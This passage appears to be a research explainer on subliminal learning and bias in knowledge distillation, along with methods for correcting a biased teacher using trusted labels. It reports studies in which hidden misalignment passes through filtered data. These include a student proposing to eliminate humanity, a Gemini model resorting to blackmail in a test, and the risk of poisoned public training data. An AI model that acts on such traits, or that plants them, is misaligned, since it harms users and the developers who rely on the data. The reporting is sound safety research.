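The study, published in Nature in April 2026, used copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed one copy to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a second copy that had not been given the instruction on the remaining lists. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose owls more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. Students trained on a neutral model's numbers chose owls 12% of the time.

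The team then used a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers. They also deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The student still gave some dangerous answers to ordinary questions. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering.

The evidence suggests that the filter did not simply miss clues to the trait. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that it had, Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at matching them to the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each reply also destroys the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), although any number with a secret meaning would still be there.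 The strongest evidence is that the effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same or very similar base models, whereas an ordinary clue should affect any student.

The traits in the study were simple, such as favourite animals and trees, which the researchers see as a limitation, according to Nature Asia. A habit of judgement, like the chess master's attachment to bishops, might not pass to a student in the same way.

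### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the network has its usual outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on digits using only the usual outputs, but the extra outputs change too because they depend on the same earlier layers. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher learns to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student gains some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits, even though it trains on no digit images or labels.

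Their theorem explains why the shared starting weights matter. Take a tiny network with two weights, a and b, and two outputs:

number output = a + 2b

owl output = 3a + b

Both weights start at zero. A training step that raises the owl output changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that output, so a rises to 0.3 and b to 0.1. The teacher's owl output is now 1.0, and its number output has moved to 0.5 as a side effect.

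The student also starts at zero and trains only to match the teacher's number output of 0.5. Its step raises a to 0.1 and b to 0.2, a ratio of 1 to 2. Its owl output is now 3 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, half the teacher's, although nothing in its training concerned owls.

This is not a lucky choice of numbers. Write g for the effects of the weights on the number output, here (1, 2), and h for their effects on the owl output, here (3, 1). The teacher's step changes its number output in proportion to g · h. The student's step then changes its owl output in proportion to

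(g · h) × (g · h) = (g · h)²

A square cannot be negative, so the student either moves towards owls or, if g · h is zero, stays where it is.

Now suppose the student is a different network, whose owl output is 3a − 2b. Matching the same number output again moves a to 0.1 and b to 0.2, but the owl output becomes −0.1. The two factors now come from different networks, so their product can have either sign. In a large network, the effect of each weight depends on all the other weights, so two networks with the same design but different starting weights behave like two different formulas.

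The guarantee covers one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not extend to a long training run once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. As the change in the teacher grows, the student at first gets a clearer signal, but eventually it can recover a smaller share of it. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) offers evidence from the digit experiment that the student's steps can keep pointing in the teacher's direction throughout training.

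An experiment suggests that the links between numbers and animals are arbitrary and specific to each network. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used lists of random numbers and no teacher. They estimated how strongly training on each number would push the model towards a chosen animal, then trained it on the same lists while ignoring some of the numbers that would push it away from that animal. This changed which animal the model named as its favourite. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in their random choices.

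### How small differences add up to a trait

The theorem does not say how much of a trait gets through in practice. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, traced the process from the teacher's data to the student's behaviour. They began by measuring how strongly each number list reflects the teacher's instruction:

gap = log P(list, given the owl instruction) − average log P(list, given a neutral instruction)

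Suppose the teacher continues a list with 7 or 3. Under the owl instruction it picks 7 with a probability of 60%, and under a neutral one 50%. The gap is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for a 7 and ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for a 3. Since the teacher generates its data under the owl instruction, 7 comes up more often, and the average gap is

0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.02

Liu and colleagues prove that this average is never negative, and that it is zero only if the instruction doesn't affect the numbers. No single list reveals the teacher's trait, but thousands of them together lean slightly in one direction. Training on them then moves the student in the same direction the instruction would have, as long as these small shifts add up faster than the noise. The researchers call this trait-direction drift.

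Over single training steps, the gap correlated only weakly with the drift (0.05 to 0.27). When ten students were each trained for 200 steps on lists with a similar gap, the correlations rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Some of that rise must come from averaging, since each student's result pools many lists, so not all of it is evidence that the drift accumulates.

The researchers got better evidence by penalizing the student whenever it drifted too far along the trait's direction, while leaving the rest of the training unchanged. The students were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each with a teacher from the same base model.

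| Student and trait | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen, dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen, whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, owl | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% |

The penalty barely reduced Qwen's accuracy on the number task and lowered Llama's by about four percentage points in the animal tests. It works only against a trait that the developer already knows to look for. The transfer was also erratic. The rates for most animals varied widely between runs, and Llama picked up almost no preference for the other four animals and almost no tendency to give harmful answers.

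Almost nothing passed between different base models. In this test, each student trained on the 10,000 of its teacher's 40,000 lists that reflected the trait most strongly, as measured by the student's own probabilities. Qwen students gave harmful answers 45.2% of the time after learning from a Qwen teacher, 0.4% after a Llama teacher and never after a teacher based on Google's Gemma. Gemma students chose owls 29.3% of the time after a Gemma teacher and about 2% after the others. In five of the six mixed pairs, the chosen lists had a larger average owl gap at the start than the lists from the student's own model. These lists carried the signal, but they didn't keep pushing the student in the same direction as training went on.

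Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the owl instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. Students learned a similar vector. When the researchers cancelled the vector in the teacher but kept the instruction, the teacher's numbers passed on almost none of the preference. When they added the vector without the instruction, the numbers did pass on the preference.

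This also helps predict which traits will transfer. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vectors could not change Qwen's stated favourite, and students did not acquire those preferences. Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning only when they trained a small set of added weights, a common way to fine-tune with less compute, and not when they retrained the whole model. That may limit the risk for companies that retrain the whole model.

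The need for a shared base model offers limited protection, because developers often train new versions of a model on the output of older ones. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for Nature, told Live Science that someone could also publish useful training data generated by a model with a hidden malicious goal, and that this data would affect anyone who fine-tuned the same base model on it. He thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

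### Misaligned and aligned teachers

Number lists are an artificial test because nobody needs a model that continues them. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried something closer to ordinary distillation in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (May 2026). They made a teacher by fine-tuning a safe model on harmful answers of one narrow kind, such as bad medical advice. The student, a fresh copy of the same safe model, learned from the teacher on harmless prompts. Another model removed any harmful replies from the teacher's data.

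They compared three training methods. The student could imitate the teacher's replies, match the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, or write its own replies and have the teacher score them. For Llama, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. The students finished in between:

| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
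| Imitating the teacher's replies | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Writing replies for the teacher to score | 67.2% | 24.5% |

With general prompts, a student trained to imitate the teacher moved about two thirds of the way from the original model to the teacher, and one trained to match the teacher's probabilities moved 85% of the way. Training on mathematics transferred much less, even with more than six times as many examples.

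The third method is the most surprising because the student never trained on anything the teacher wrote. Scoring might have rewarded harmful replies that the student occasionally produced by chance. To check this, the researchers removed such replies before each update in a test with Qwen. They discarded 15% to 20% of the replies, but the student became just as misaligned.

In another test, the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the official solutions to the mathematics problems. It still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, three times the original rate. The solutions were all correct, so the misalignment must have come through the probabilities.

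The researchers also separated the effect of the teacher from the effect of the text's source. One teacher had learned to be harmful when tutoring people about medicine, and another when summarising texts about sport. Students of the medical teacher gave misaligned answers in about 52% of tests, whichever teacher had written the text. Students of the sports teacher did so in 13% to 16%. The choice of data affects how much misalignment students acquire, but the teacher largely determines the contexts in which it appears.

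Aligned teachers had a stronger effect. Askin and colleagues trained already misaligned students with an aligned teacher, and all three methods brought the students close to the original model's level. An aligned teacher could do this even with the same harmful text that had misaligned the student, because the student was learning the teacher's probabilities for that text rather than the text itself.

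The researchers suggest that alignment passes almost completely, and misalignment only in part, possibly because of the models' earlier safety training. On this view, a little narrow fine-tuning pushes a model away from a well-established pattern of behaviour, and learning from an aligned teacher only has to bring it back.

This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the researchers filtered only the misaligned teachers' data. They think the filter partly explains why those teachers' students fell short. The scoring may also exaggerate the recovery. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment, so a student whose answers improve from 25 to 35 appears to have fully recovered. A fairer test would repeat the comparison with a model that had little safety training and filter both sets of data equally.

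### Bias that distillation spreads or makes worse

Ordinary distillation has a similar problem without any hidden trait. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared students that learned partly from a teacher's probabilities with identical networks that learned only from the true labels. When teacher and student had the same 34-layer design, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. That drop is only about 13 extra mistakes, since ten classes contain about 500 test images, but accuracy on the worst ten fell in all six pairs of networks they tried, by 0.4 to 3.8 points.

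The effect depends on the data. On CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images with equally common classes, distillation improved accuracy even on the worst class. When the researchers made some classes rare, average accuracy still rose by 2.2 points, but accuracy on the worst class fell by 1.5 points. On a ten-class set changed in the same way, the worst class gained 4.4 points, so rarity alone does not explain the harm. On census records, distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. Lukasik et al. (2022) later proved that distillation can harm small groups in certain regression problems.

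Lukasik and colleagues trace the damage to classes where the teacher is confidently wrong about new images. A large teacher is usually right about its training images. But a student that learns to generalise like the teacher will fail on the same new images, even if every label it trained on was correct.

Ojha, Li and colleagues, in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, explain how correct labels can carry so much information about the teacher. Suppose a teacher scores each case with a linear formula that has m weights and a constant. If a student knows only which side of the cutoff each case falls on, many formulas fit. But with the exact scores of m + 1 suitable cases, it can solve for the weights and the constant, and so match the teacher exactly, even on cases it has never seen. The student needs the teacher's scores, not just its answers, but it doesn't need to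 share the teacher's starting weights.

Real networks copy their teachers less exactly, but they still pick up useful and harmful properties together. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to ignore changes of colour, so that it gave the same answer to an image and a recoloured copy 92.5% of the time. The figure was 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher and 82.1% for one that learned from the teacher's probabilities, although neither the second student nor its training data included recoloured images. In another experiment, a student that classified faces by gender was about equally accurate for every race before distillation. Its teacher was more accurate overall but worse on one racial group. Distillation made the student more accurate overall, but that group gained less than the others, so the student's accuracy was no longer about equal across races.

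The exaggerated confidence that Nagarajan and colleagues found can also make a bias worse. In most of their language tasks, where the teacher was already confident, the student was even more so. If the teacher is confidently wrong, such a student will be wrong with even more confidence.

Their analysis of linear regression puts a formula to distillation's preference for dominant patterns. A teacher that trains for a time T learns a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of a pattern, where λ is large for patterns that dominate the data. A student that learns from this teacher for a time t ends up with

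(1 − e^(−λT)) × (1 − e^(−λt))

of the pattern. Suppose both train equally long, with λT = 3 for a common pattern and 0.3 for a rare one. The teacher learns 95% of the common pattern and 26% of the rare one, while the student learns 90% and 7%. If the rare pattern is noise, the student benefits from losing it. If it is what distinguishes an unusual class, the student loses something it needs, which would fit the falls that Lukasik and colleagues measured.

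Resistance to a bias also transfers poorly from teacher to student. A network may learn to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them, and fail to recognise one standing on land. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, trained teachers with eight methods that discourage such shortcuts, then distilled the teachers into smaller students. The students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary tests and 7.3 points below them on tests where the shortcut fails.

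A smaller network would do worse anyway, so a better comparison is with a network of the same size trained by the same method without a teacher. Having a teacher improved ordinary performance by 1.4 points on average but made almost no difference where the shortcut fails. Larger teachers did not reliably help, and students close to their teacher's size kept more of its resistance to the shortcut. Better training data helped most, reducing the 7.3-point shortfall to 5.4 points.

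### What a filter can remove

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* tests filtering on two traits that had appeared in the company's own models: refusing to believe that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example replies.) The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on replies to 10,000 prompts. The model acquired both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the replies, but not when they came from the models that had supplied the original training data for Olmo, an open model.

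In about 7% of the prompts, one of the replies mentioned a date. Using the Olmo replies for those prompts removed the confusion about dates, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same two changes to the 5% of prompts that involved role-play had the same effects on blackmail. The team suspects that milder signs of the traits remained in the other replies, or that the student inferred a general character from those replies and acquired the traits as part of it.

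As with the filtered chess moves, deleting an answer does not give the student a better one, so the student relies on what it can infer from the rest of the data. Filtering is therefore most likely to work when the bias appears in recognisable outputs, the student cannot infer it from the remaining data, and the student has another source for the right answer.

Filtering cannot remove the owl preference from the number lists, because no single list looks wrong and the preference lies in slight differences across all of them. A filter that checks only the text will also miss a bias in the probabilities attached to a correct answer. If a teacher labels its training images correctly but mislabels new ones, there are no wrong training labels to delete. Removing doubtful labels from a rare class could even harm the student by leaving it fewer examples of that class.

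Rewriting the teacher's output is a more drastic measure, but the evidence on whether it works conflicts. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites work in which paraphrasing destroyed the hidden signal, while Liu and colleagues cite a study in which the trait survived rewriting when teacher and student were the same model. Choosing a student with a different base model blocks most subliminal transfer, but it would not have prevented the confusion about dates, which passed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash even though they had different starting weights.

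## Correcting a biased teacher with trusted feedback

Several recent methods use trusted labels to correct the teacher, whereas a filter can only delete its doubtful outputs. Some estimate the student's errors or adjust a copy of the teacher, and others repair individual labels or decide how much weight to give the teacher.

### Fitting the teacher to the student's errors

In March 2026, Yamamoto and Wainwright proposed Residual-as-Teacher, a method for a student with two sets of data. The source data have trusted labels. The target data are the cases the student will face, and they have no labels. The method allows for covariate shift, which means that the mix of cases may differ between the two sets but the relationship between a case and its right answer stays the same. For example, a chess program might have trusted labels mostly for open positions but have to play mostly blocked ones.

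The student could train on the source labels alone, but a simple student can only approximate the truth, and the best approximation depends on where it will be used. Suppose the truth is y = x² and the student can learn only a straight line through zero. The line that best fits the points at x = 1 and x = 2 has a slope of 1.8, while the best line for x = 2 and x = 3 has a slope of 2.7. A more flexible teacher could learn the curve from the source data and provide the student with a training target at x = 3.

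Instead of having the teacher label the target data, Yamamoto and Wainwright use it to estimate the student's errors:

1. The student makes a prediction for each source case. Comparing these with the trusted labels gives the student's errors, or residuals.
2. The teacher trains on these residuals, so that it learns to predict the student's error in a given case.
3. The teacher estimates the student's errors on the target data.
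4. The student subtracts some or all of each estimated error from its own prediction, retrains on the results, and returns to the first step.

The teacher in this method is a procedure for learning from data, not a fixed set of opinions. A chess master could be the teacher only by studying the student's mistakes again in each round.

A small example shows why this can remove a bias. The true slope of a line is 2, there is no noise, and the teacher recovers only 60% of any slope it is fitted to. A student that copies the teacher's labels learns a slope of 1.2, no matter how many labels it gets.

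With residual updates, the student starts at 0, so its error is 2. The teacher finds 60% of that, and the student moves to 1.2. The remaining error is 0.8, of which the teacher finds 0.48, so the student moves to 1.68. The next two rounds take it to 1.87 and 1.95. If the teacher recovers a fraction r of any slope, then after k rounds

remaining error = 2 × (1 − r)ᵏ

so the student approaches the right answer as long as r is between 0 and 2. A teacher that overshoots by more than that is still usable if the student takes smaller steps. But if r is 0, nothing is corrected, and if r is negative, every round makes the student worse.

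A real teacher may recover some patterns well and others not at all. If it finds 60% of the student's errors in open positions and none in blocked ones, the updates will fix the student's play in open positions and leave its play in blocked positions unchanged.

### What the theorem guarantees

Yamamoto and Wainwright prove their main result for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits flexible curves but shrinks them towards zero to avoid fitting noise. The teacher is biased because it always shrinks by a fixed amount, λ. If a pattern appears in the source data with strength s, the teacher recovers a fraction

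s / (s + λ)

of it. With λ = 0.4, it recovers 60% of a pattern of strength 0.6, as in the example above, but only 1% of a pattern of strength 0.004. Repeated updates can still correct the weak pattern, though it takes 69 rounds to halve the error. They also pick up more noise along the way, so the student needs some shrinkage of its own, which the researchers are free to tune.

The theorem says that there are problems of this kind where direct matching never gets below a fixed level of error. More source labels do not help, and neither does tuning the student. On the same problems, the error of the residual method falls towards zero in proportion to

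n^(−2β/(2α + 1))

where n is the number of source labels, and α and β describe how quickly patterns fade, from the strongest to the weakest, in the source and target data. No method using the same data can improve on this rate. If α and β are both 1, the exponent is −2/3, so a thousand times as many labels reduce the squared error a hundredfold.

The assumptions are fairly strong. The student and teacher use the same kernel, so both can express the truth, and the trusted labels are right on average. The proof also assumes that the source and target data share the same underlying patterns in different strengths. The teacher underestimates every pattern but never reverses one, which is a much milder fault than a false belief like the chess master's.

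The simulations agree with the theorem. In one set, the target inputs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the source inputs had a standard deviation of 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. The residual method improved at the predicted rate in all three cases, while direct matching levelled off. The same thing happened with small neural networks when the teacher had only two hidden units (the internal units that let a network learn curves), although the theorem does not cover such networks.

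The results on real images were less one-sided. The test used ImageNette, which has 13,394 photographs in ten classes that are easy to tell apart. The labelled source images were clean, and the target images were pixelated or blurred to one of five levels. An existing network reduced each image to 40 numbers, from which a linear student predicted the class. One teacher had four units in its first layer, which made it strongly biased, and another had 16.

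Over 100 random splits of the data, the residual method did better than direct matching on heavily corrupted images and slightly worse on lightly corrupted ones. The original network classified 98% of the clean images correctly, so there was little to correct at low corruption, and the noise from repeated estimates probably outweighed the reduction in bias. The residual method helped under both teachers when the images were pixelated, but when they were blurred it helped much more under the strongly biased teacher.

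### Recalibrating a language-model teacher

*Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proposes IterCaL, a related method for language models. A verifier can grade answers to the source questions, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, but the student has to learn to answer target questions that nobody grades. IterCaL uses the source grades to adjust a copy of the teacher, which then guides the student on the target questions.

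Each round begins with a source question. The method takes the teacher's answer up to a random point and considers two possible next tokens, one from the teacher and one from the student. A third model, the pretrained reference model, picks one of the two according to its own probabilities and finishes the answer. The verifier gives the answer a reward R between 0 and 1, and the method keeps the result with probability

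exp((R − 1) / c)

where c controls how closely the final student should stay to the reference model. With c = 1, the method keeps every right answer and 37% of the wrong ones. So if the reference model picks the two tokens equally often and only one of them leads to a right answer, that token makes up 73% of the results kept. The copy of the teacher adjusts its probabilities towards these proportions.

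The student then answers some target questions and trains to bring its probabilities closer to the adjusted copy's. In the next round, the improved student supplies the alternative token.

Hu and colleagues prove that the student approaches the best model its design could reach if it trained on the true target rewards, with a penalty for departing from the reference model. Progress could be slow. The bound on the remaining loss falls with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so reducing the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. A thousand rounds would use only 1,000 graded answers, but about 1.5 million ungraded answers from the student.

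They also prove that direct matching can miss the best student even when the teacher is stronger than every student. Their example has eight yes-or-no target questions in two groups of four. The student is so simple that it must give every question in a group the same probability of "yes". The right answer is "yes" for three questions in the first group and two in the second. The teacher gives the ideal probabilities on six questions and leans slightly towards "yes" on the other two, one of which should be "no".

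| | Chance of "yes", group 1 | Chance of "yes", group 2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Varies by question | Varies by question | 67.7% |
| Best student | 62.2% | 50.0% | 53.1% |
| Student that matches the teacher | 57.7% | 57.0% | 51.9% |

A student trained to match the teacher assigns nearly the same probability in both groups, because the teacher's low-confidence predictions obscure the difference between them. Pulling the student harder towards the reference model only moves both probabilities closer to 50%. IterCaL would find the best student, because the source questions make it possible to tell the two doubtful cases apart.

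Direct matching loses only about one percentage point here. "Best" also includes the penalty for departing from the reference model, and a student that ignored the penalty could reach 61%. The example therefore proves that copying a stronger teacher can be the wrong goal, but not that the loss is usually large.

The convergence proof assumes realizability, which means that a single setting of the adjustable copy gives the ideal probabilities at every point in every answer, for both source and target questions. What the copy learns from the source questions then applies automatically to the target questions. The assumption is plausible if the same rules decide what is correct in both, as in mathematics, but less so for a bias that takes many forms. KataGo, for instance, learned to handle some rings of stones but remained vulnerable to others.

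If the copy fits the source questions exactly but the target questions only approximately, the extra loss is at most

2 × c × H × δ

where H is the length of an answer in tokens and δ is the copy's largest error in the logarithm of any token's probability. For an answer of 500 tokens, with c = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 1.0. Since rewards run from 0 to 1, that guarantee is worthless, although the actual loss may be far smaller.

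IterCaL is so far only a theory. Hu and colleagues prove their results for models with fixed features and a single adjustable layer, and they leave tests on language models to future work. A partly corrected copy may also be a problem. When Cheng and colleagues distilled image and language models that had unlearned only part of a bias, the remaining bias was sometimes worse in the students.

### Repairing labels one at a time

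If every training example has a trusted label, the teacher's mistakes are easy to find. *Can Students Beyond The Teacher?* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) compares the teacher's top answer with the true label for each image. If they match, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as usual; otherwise, the method changes the probabilities first.

Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the teacher gives 20% to cat, 70% to fox and 10% to dog. The method averages the probability of the true class, cat, with 100% and the probability of the teacher's top prediction, fox, with 0%, which gives 60% and 35%. It then rescales these two so that they add up to their original total of 90%. The result is 57% cat, 33% fox and 10% dog, which still reflects the cat's resemblance to a fox.

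The researchers intend the true class always to have the highest probability, but their formula does not guarantee this. Suppose the true class is cat, and the teacher gives 2% to cat, 34% to fox, 33% to dog and 31% to rabbit. The repaired label is 27% cat, 9% fox, 33% dog and 31% rabbit, so the student would learn that dog is the most likely class.

Training starts with an emphasis on the images the teacher got right and gradually shifts to the repaired labels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, this worked remarkably well:

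| Model and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.3% |
| Student without a teacher | 69.8% |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 71.6% |
| Student, repaired labels only | 73.9% |
| Student, wrong labels removed | 79.7% |
| Student, both methods | 81.5% |

Most of the gain comes from removing the teacher's wrong labels. This works better than the results of filtering a weak teacher's chess moves might suggest, because the student also trains on the true label of every image, including those where the teacher's label was removed.

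The size of the gain is surprising, though, since large teachers usually make few mistakes on their training images. Students also beat their teachers by much less in other tests. On ImageNet, one student scored 73.38% and its teacher 73.31%, a difference of about 35 images in 50,000. In an object detection test, a student scored 42.10 and its teacher 42.04.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as the first distillation method that lets a student surpass its teacher, although Nagarajan and colleagues had already reported students that did so by accident. More importantly, the method is limited by its need for a true label for every example, since a developer with that many labels has less need of a teacher.

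### Weighing human labels against the teacher's

Developers of language models often have a few human labels and many more from another model. Prediction-powered inference is one way to combine them. Suppose a model approves 70% of 10,000 chatbot replies. On 100 replies that people have also judged, the model approves 72% and the people approve 60%. The model's approval rate on those 100 is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 58%.

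The same correction works in training. The method uses the human-labelled examples to estimate how far the teacher's labels push the student in the wrong direction on average, then subtracts that push. This removes the average bias, but the correction is only as precise as the human labels allow. If there are few of them, a million more labels from the teacher will not make the estimate precise.

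Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. Ignoring the noise in the teacher's abundant labels, the best weight on the human correction is

weight = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the teacher's bias in the direction of training, n is the number of human labels in each training step, and S is the variation in the human-labelled examples that the teacher's labels do not predict. This is the same trade-off that Stockfish's developers face between search scores and game results. With B = 0.2 and S = 1, the weight is 0.29 for 10 human labels and 0.80 for 100. With a better teacher, B = 0.05, it is only 0.20 for 100 labels.

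Nobody knows B in advance, so ABC-Align estimates the best weight during training. Random noise could make the bias look larger than it is, because the square of a noisy measurement is too high on average. To avoid this, the method splits the human-labelled examples in half and multiplies the disagreement in one half by the disagreement in the other. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average, but a bias remains because it appears in both.

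Frankel and colleagues tested the method on a reward model, which learns to predict which of two replies people prefer. They used about 78,000 pairs of replies and trained only the last layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy when 1% of the pairs had human labels and the teacher's labels were wrong 20% of the time. The unbiased correction reached 70%, and training on the human labels alone reached 64%.

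The teacher's errors in that test were random, so they would have averaged out anyway. A second test is more relevant because it used real models as teachers, and their disagreements with people were mostly about style, such as length and formatting. Human labels covered 5% of the pairs.

| Teacher | Agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
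|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling all the labels does more harm as the teacher gets worse, and ABC-Align avoids this by moving weight to the human labels. But two results are odd. The student did better with the Qwen teacher than with the more accurate Llama teacher. An untrained teacher also raised accuracy by five points over human labels alone. Its labels are no better than coin flips, so the gain can't come from information about what people prefer. Mixing in random labels may have stopped the student from fitting its few human labels too closely, and this may also explain some of ABC-Align's advantage with the better teachers.

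ABC-Align also did best when the researchers trained whole language models. In one test, a model with human labels for 5% of its data predicted preferences with 72% accuracy, while a model trained only on human labels reached 68% with six times as many of them. The teacher's errors were random again. In another test, on school mathematics problems, a checker graded 5% of the training problems and a noisy reward model graded the rest. The student solved 72.1% of new problems, 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than with the unbiased correction.

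### How many trusted labels are enough

The number depends on the size of the bias and the noise in the trusted labels. Suppose the labels are chess results from one kind of even position, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points per game as before. To distinguish a bias b from luck at two standard errors takes about

n = (2 × 0.39 / b)²

games. A bias of 0.2 takes about 15 games, and a bias of 0.05 takes about 240. Both figures assume that someone already knows which positions to test. If the biased positions make up 2% of a random sample, finding the same biases takes about 760 and 12,000 games.

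The teacher's labels reduce the number of trusted labels needed, but only up to a limit. Frankel and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge model is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited labels from the judge. They also cite a result by Mani and colleagues that such a correction can be worse than using the trusted labels alone, unless the judge's labels are closely enough related to the true ones.

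These results concern measuring a model's performance without bias. They don't apply to ABC-Align because it allows some bias. That is reasonable when the teacher is good, but it doesn't help someone who needs to be sure the bias is gone.

Fewer labels are enough when the correction is simple. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often a judge accepts good answers and how often it accepts bad ones. It then uses these two rates to correct the judge's verdicts on a much larger set. A thousand labels would be enough to estimate both rates well, but the rates can describe the judge's errors only if it is about equally reliable across inputs.

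### Whether the labels must cover the biased cases

A teacher's errors are often uneven, and subtracting the average error can then leave most of the error uncorrected. Suppose the chess master overrates blocked positions by 0.3 and judges all others correctly, and 10% of positions are blocked. The master's average error is 0.03. Subtracting 0.03 from every evaluation brings the average error to zero, but blocked positions are still rated 0.27 too high and the others are now rated 0.03 too low. The average squared error falls only from 0.0090 to 0.0081.

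*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) addresses this problem for language models that grade other models, by allowing the judge's error rates to differ between groups of outputs. In the chess example, this would mean correcting the master's judgments of blocked positions separately. Someone would need to know how to divide the positions into groups and have trusted labels in each one.

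ABC-Align's human labels were a random sample of the same data that the teacher labelled, so they covered every common kind of mistake in proportion to how often it occurred. A random sample can still miss a rare kind. If blocked positions make up 2% of the data, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none, and will usually contain only about two.

Residual-as-Teacher and IterCaL do not need trusted labels for the target cases, but the source cases must still reveal the pattern behind the bias. In the formula for the kernel teacher, a pattern absent from the source data has strength 0, so the teacher recovers none of it, regardless of the number of updates. Similarly, IterCaL explicitly requires the source questions to contain enough information to determine every adjustable part of the teacher's copy.

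A partial correction can do harm even when every trusted label is right. In the example with eight yes-or-no questions, only the third of the four source questions carries information about the feature that separates the two doubtful target questions. Without that source question, the copy would correct everything else and become neutral on those two targets. The student would then answer "yes" 56.2% of the time in both groups and be right 51.6% of the time, slightly less than the 51.9% it gets by copying the original teacher, whose weak leanings happened to help in the first group.

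Trusted feedback can cover the biased cases without matching the mix of cases the student will face. Yamamoto and Wainwright found that labels on source data can be more useful than the same number of labels on target data when patterns that are faint in the target data appear more strongly in the source data. In their formulas, with α = 1 and β = 1.25, the error falls as n^(−0.83) with source labels and as n^(−0.71) with target labels. Similarly, a chess trainer who suspected the master's judgement of blocked positions could collect far more results from those positions than ordinary play would supply.

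That requires suspecting the right bias. Researchers found KataGo's blind spot only when they trained an opponent to look for weaknesses. When such a search isn't possible, a random sample of trusted labels is the safest choice, though it will reveal common biases long before rare ones.
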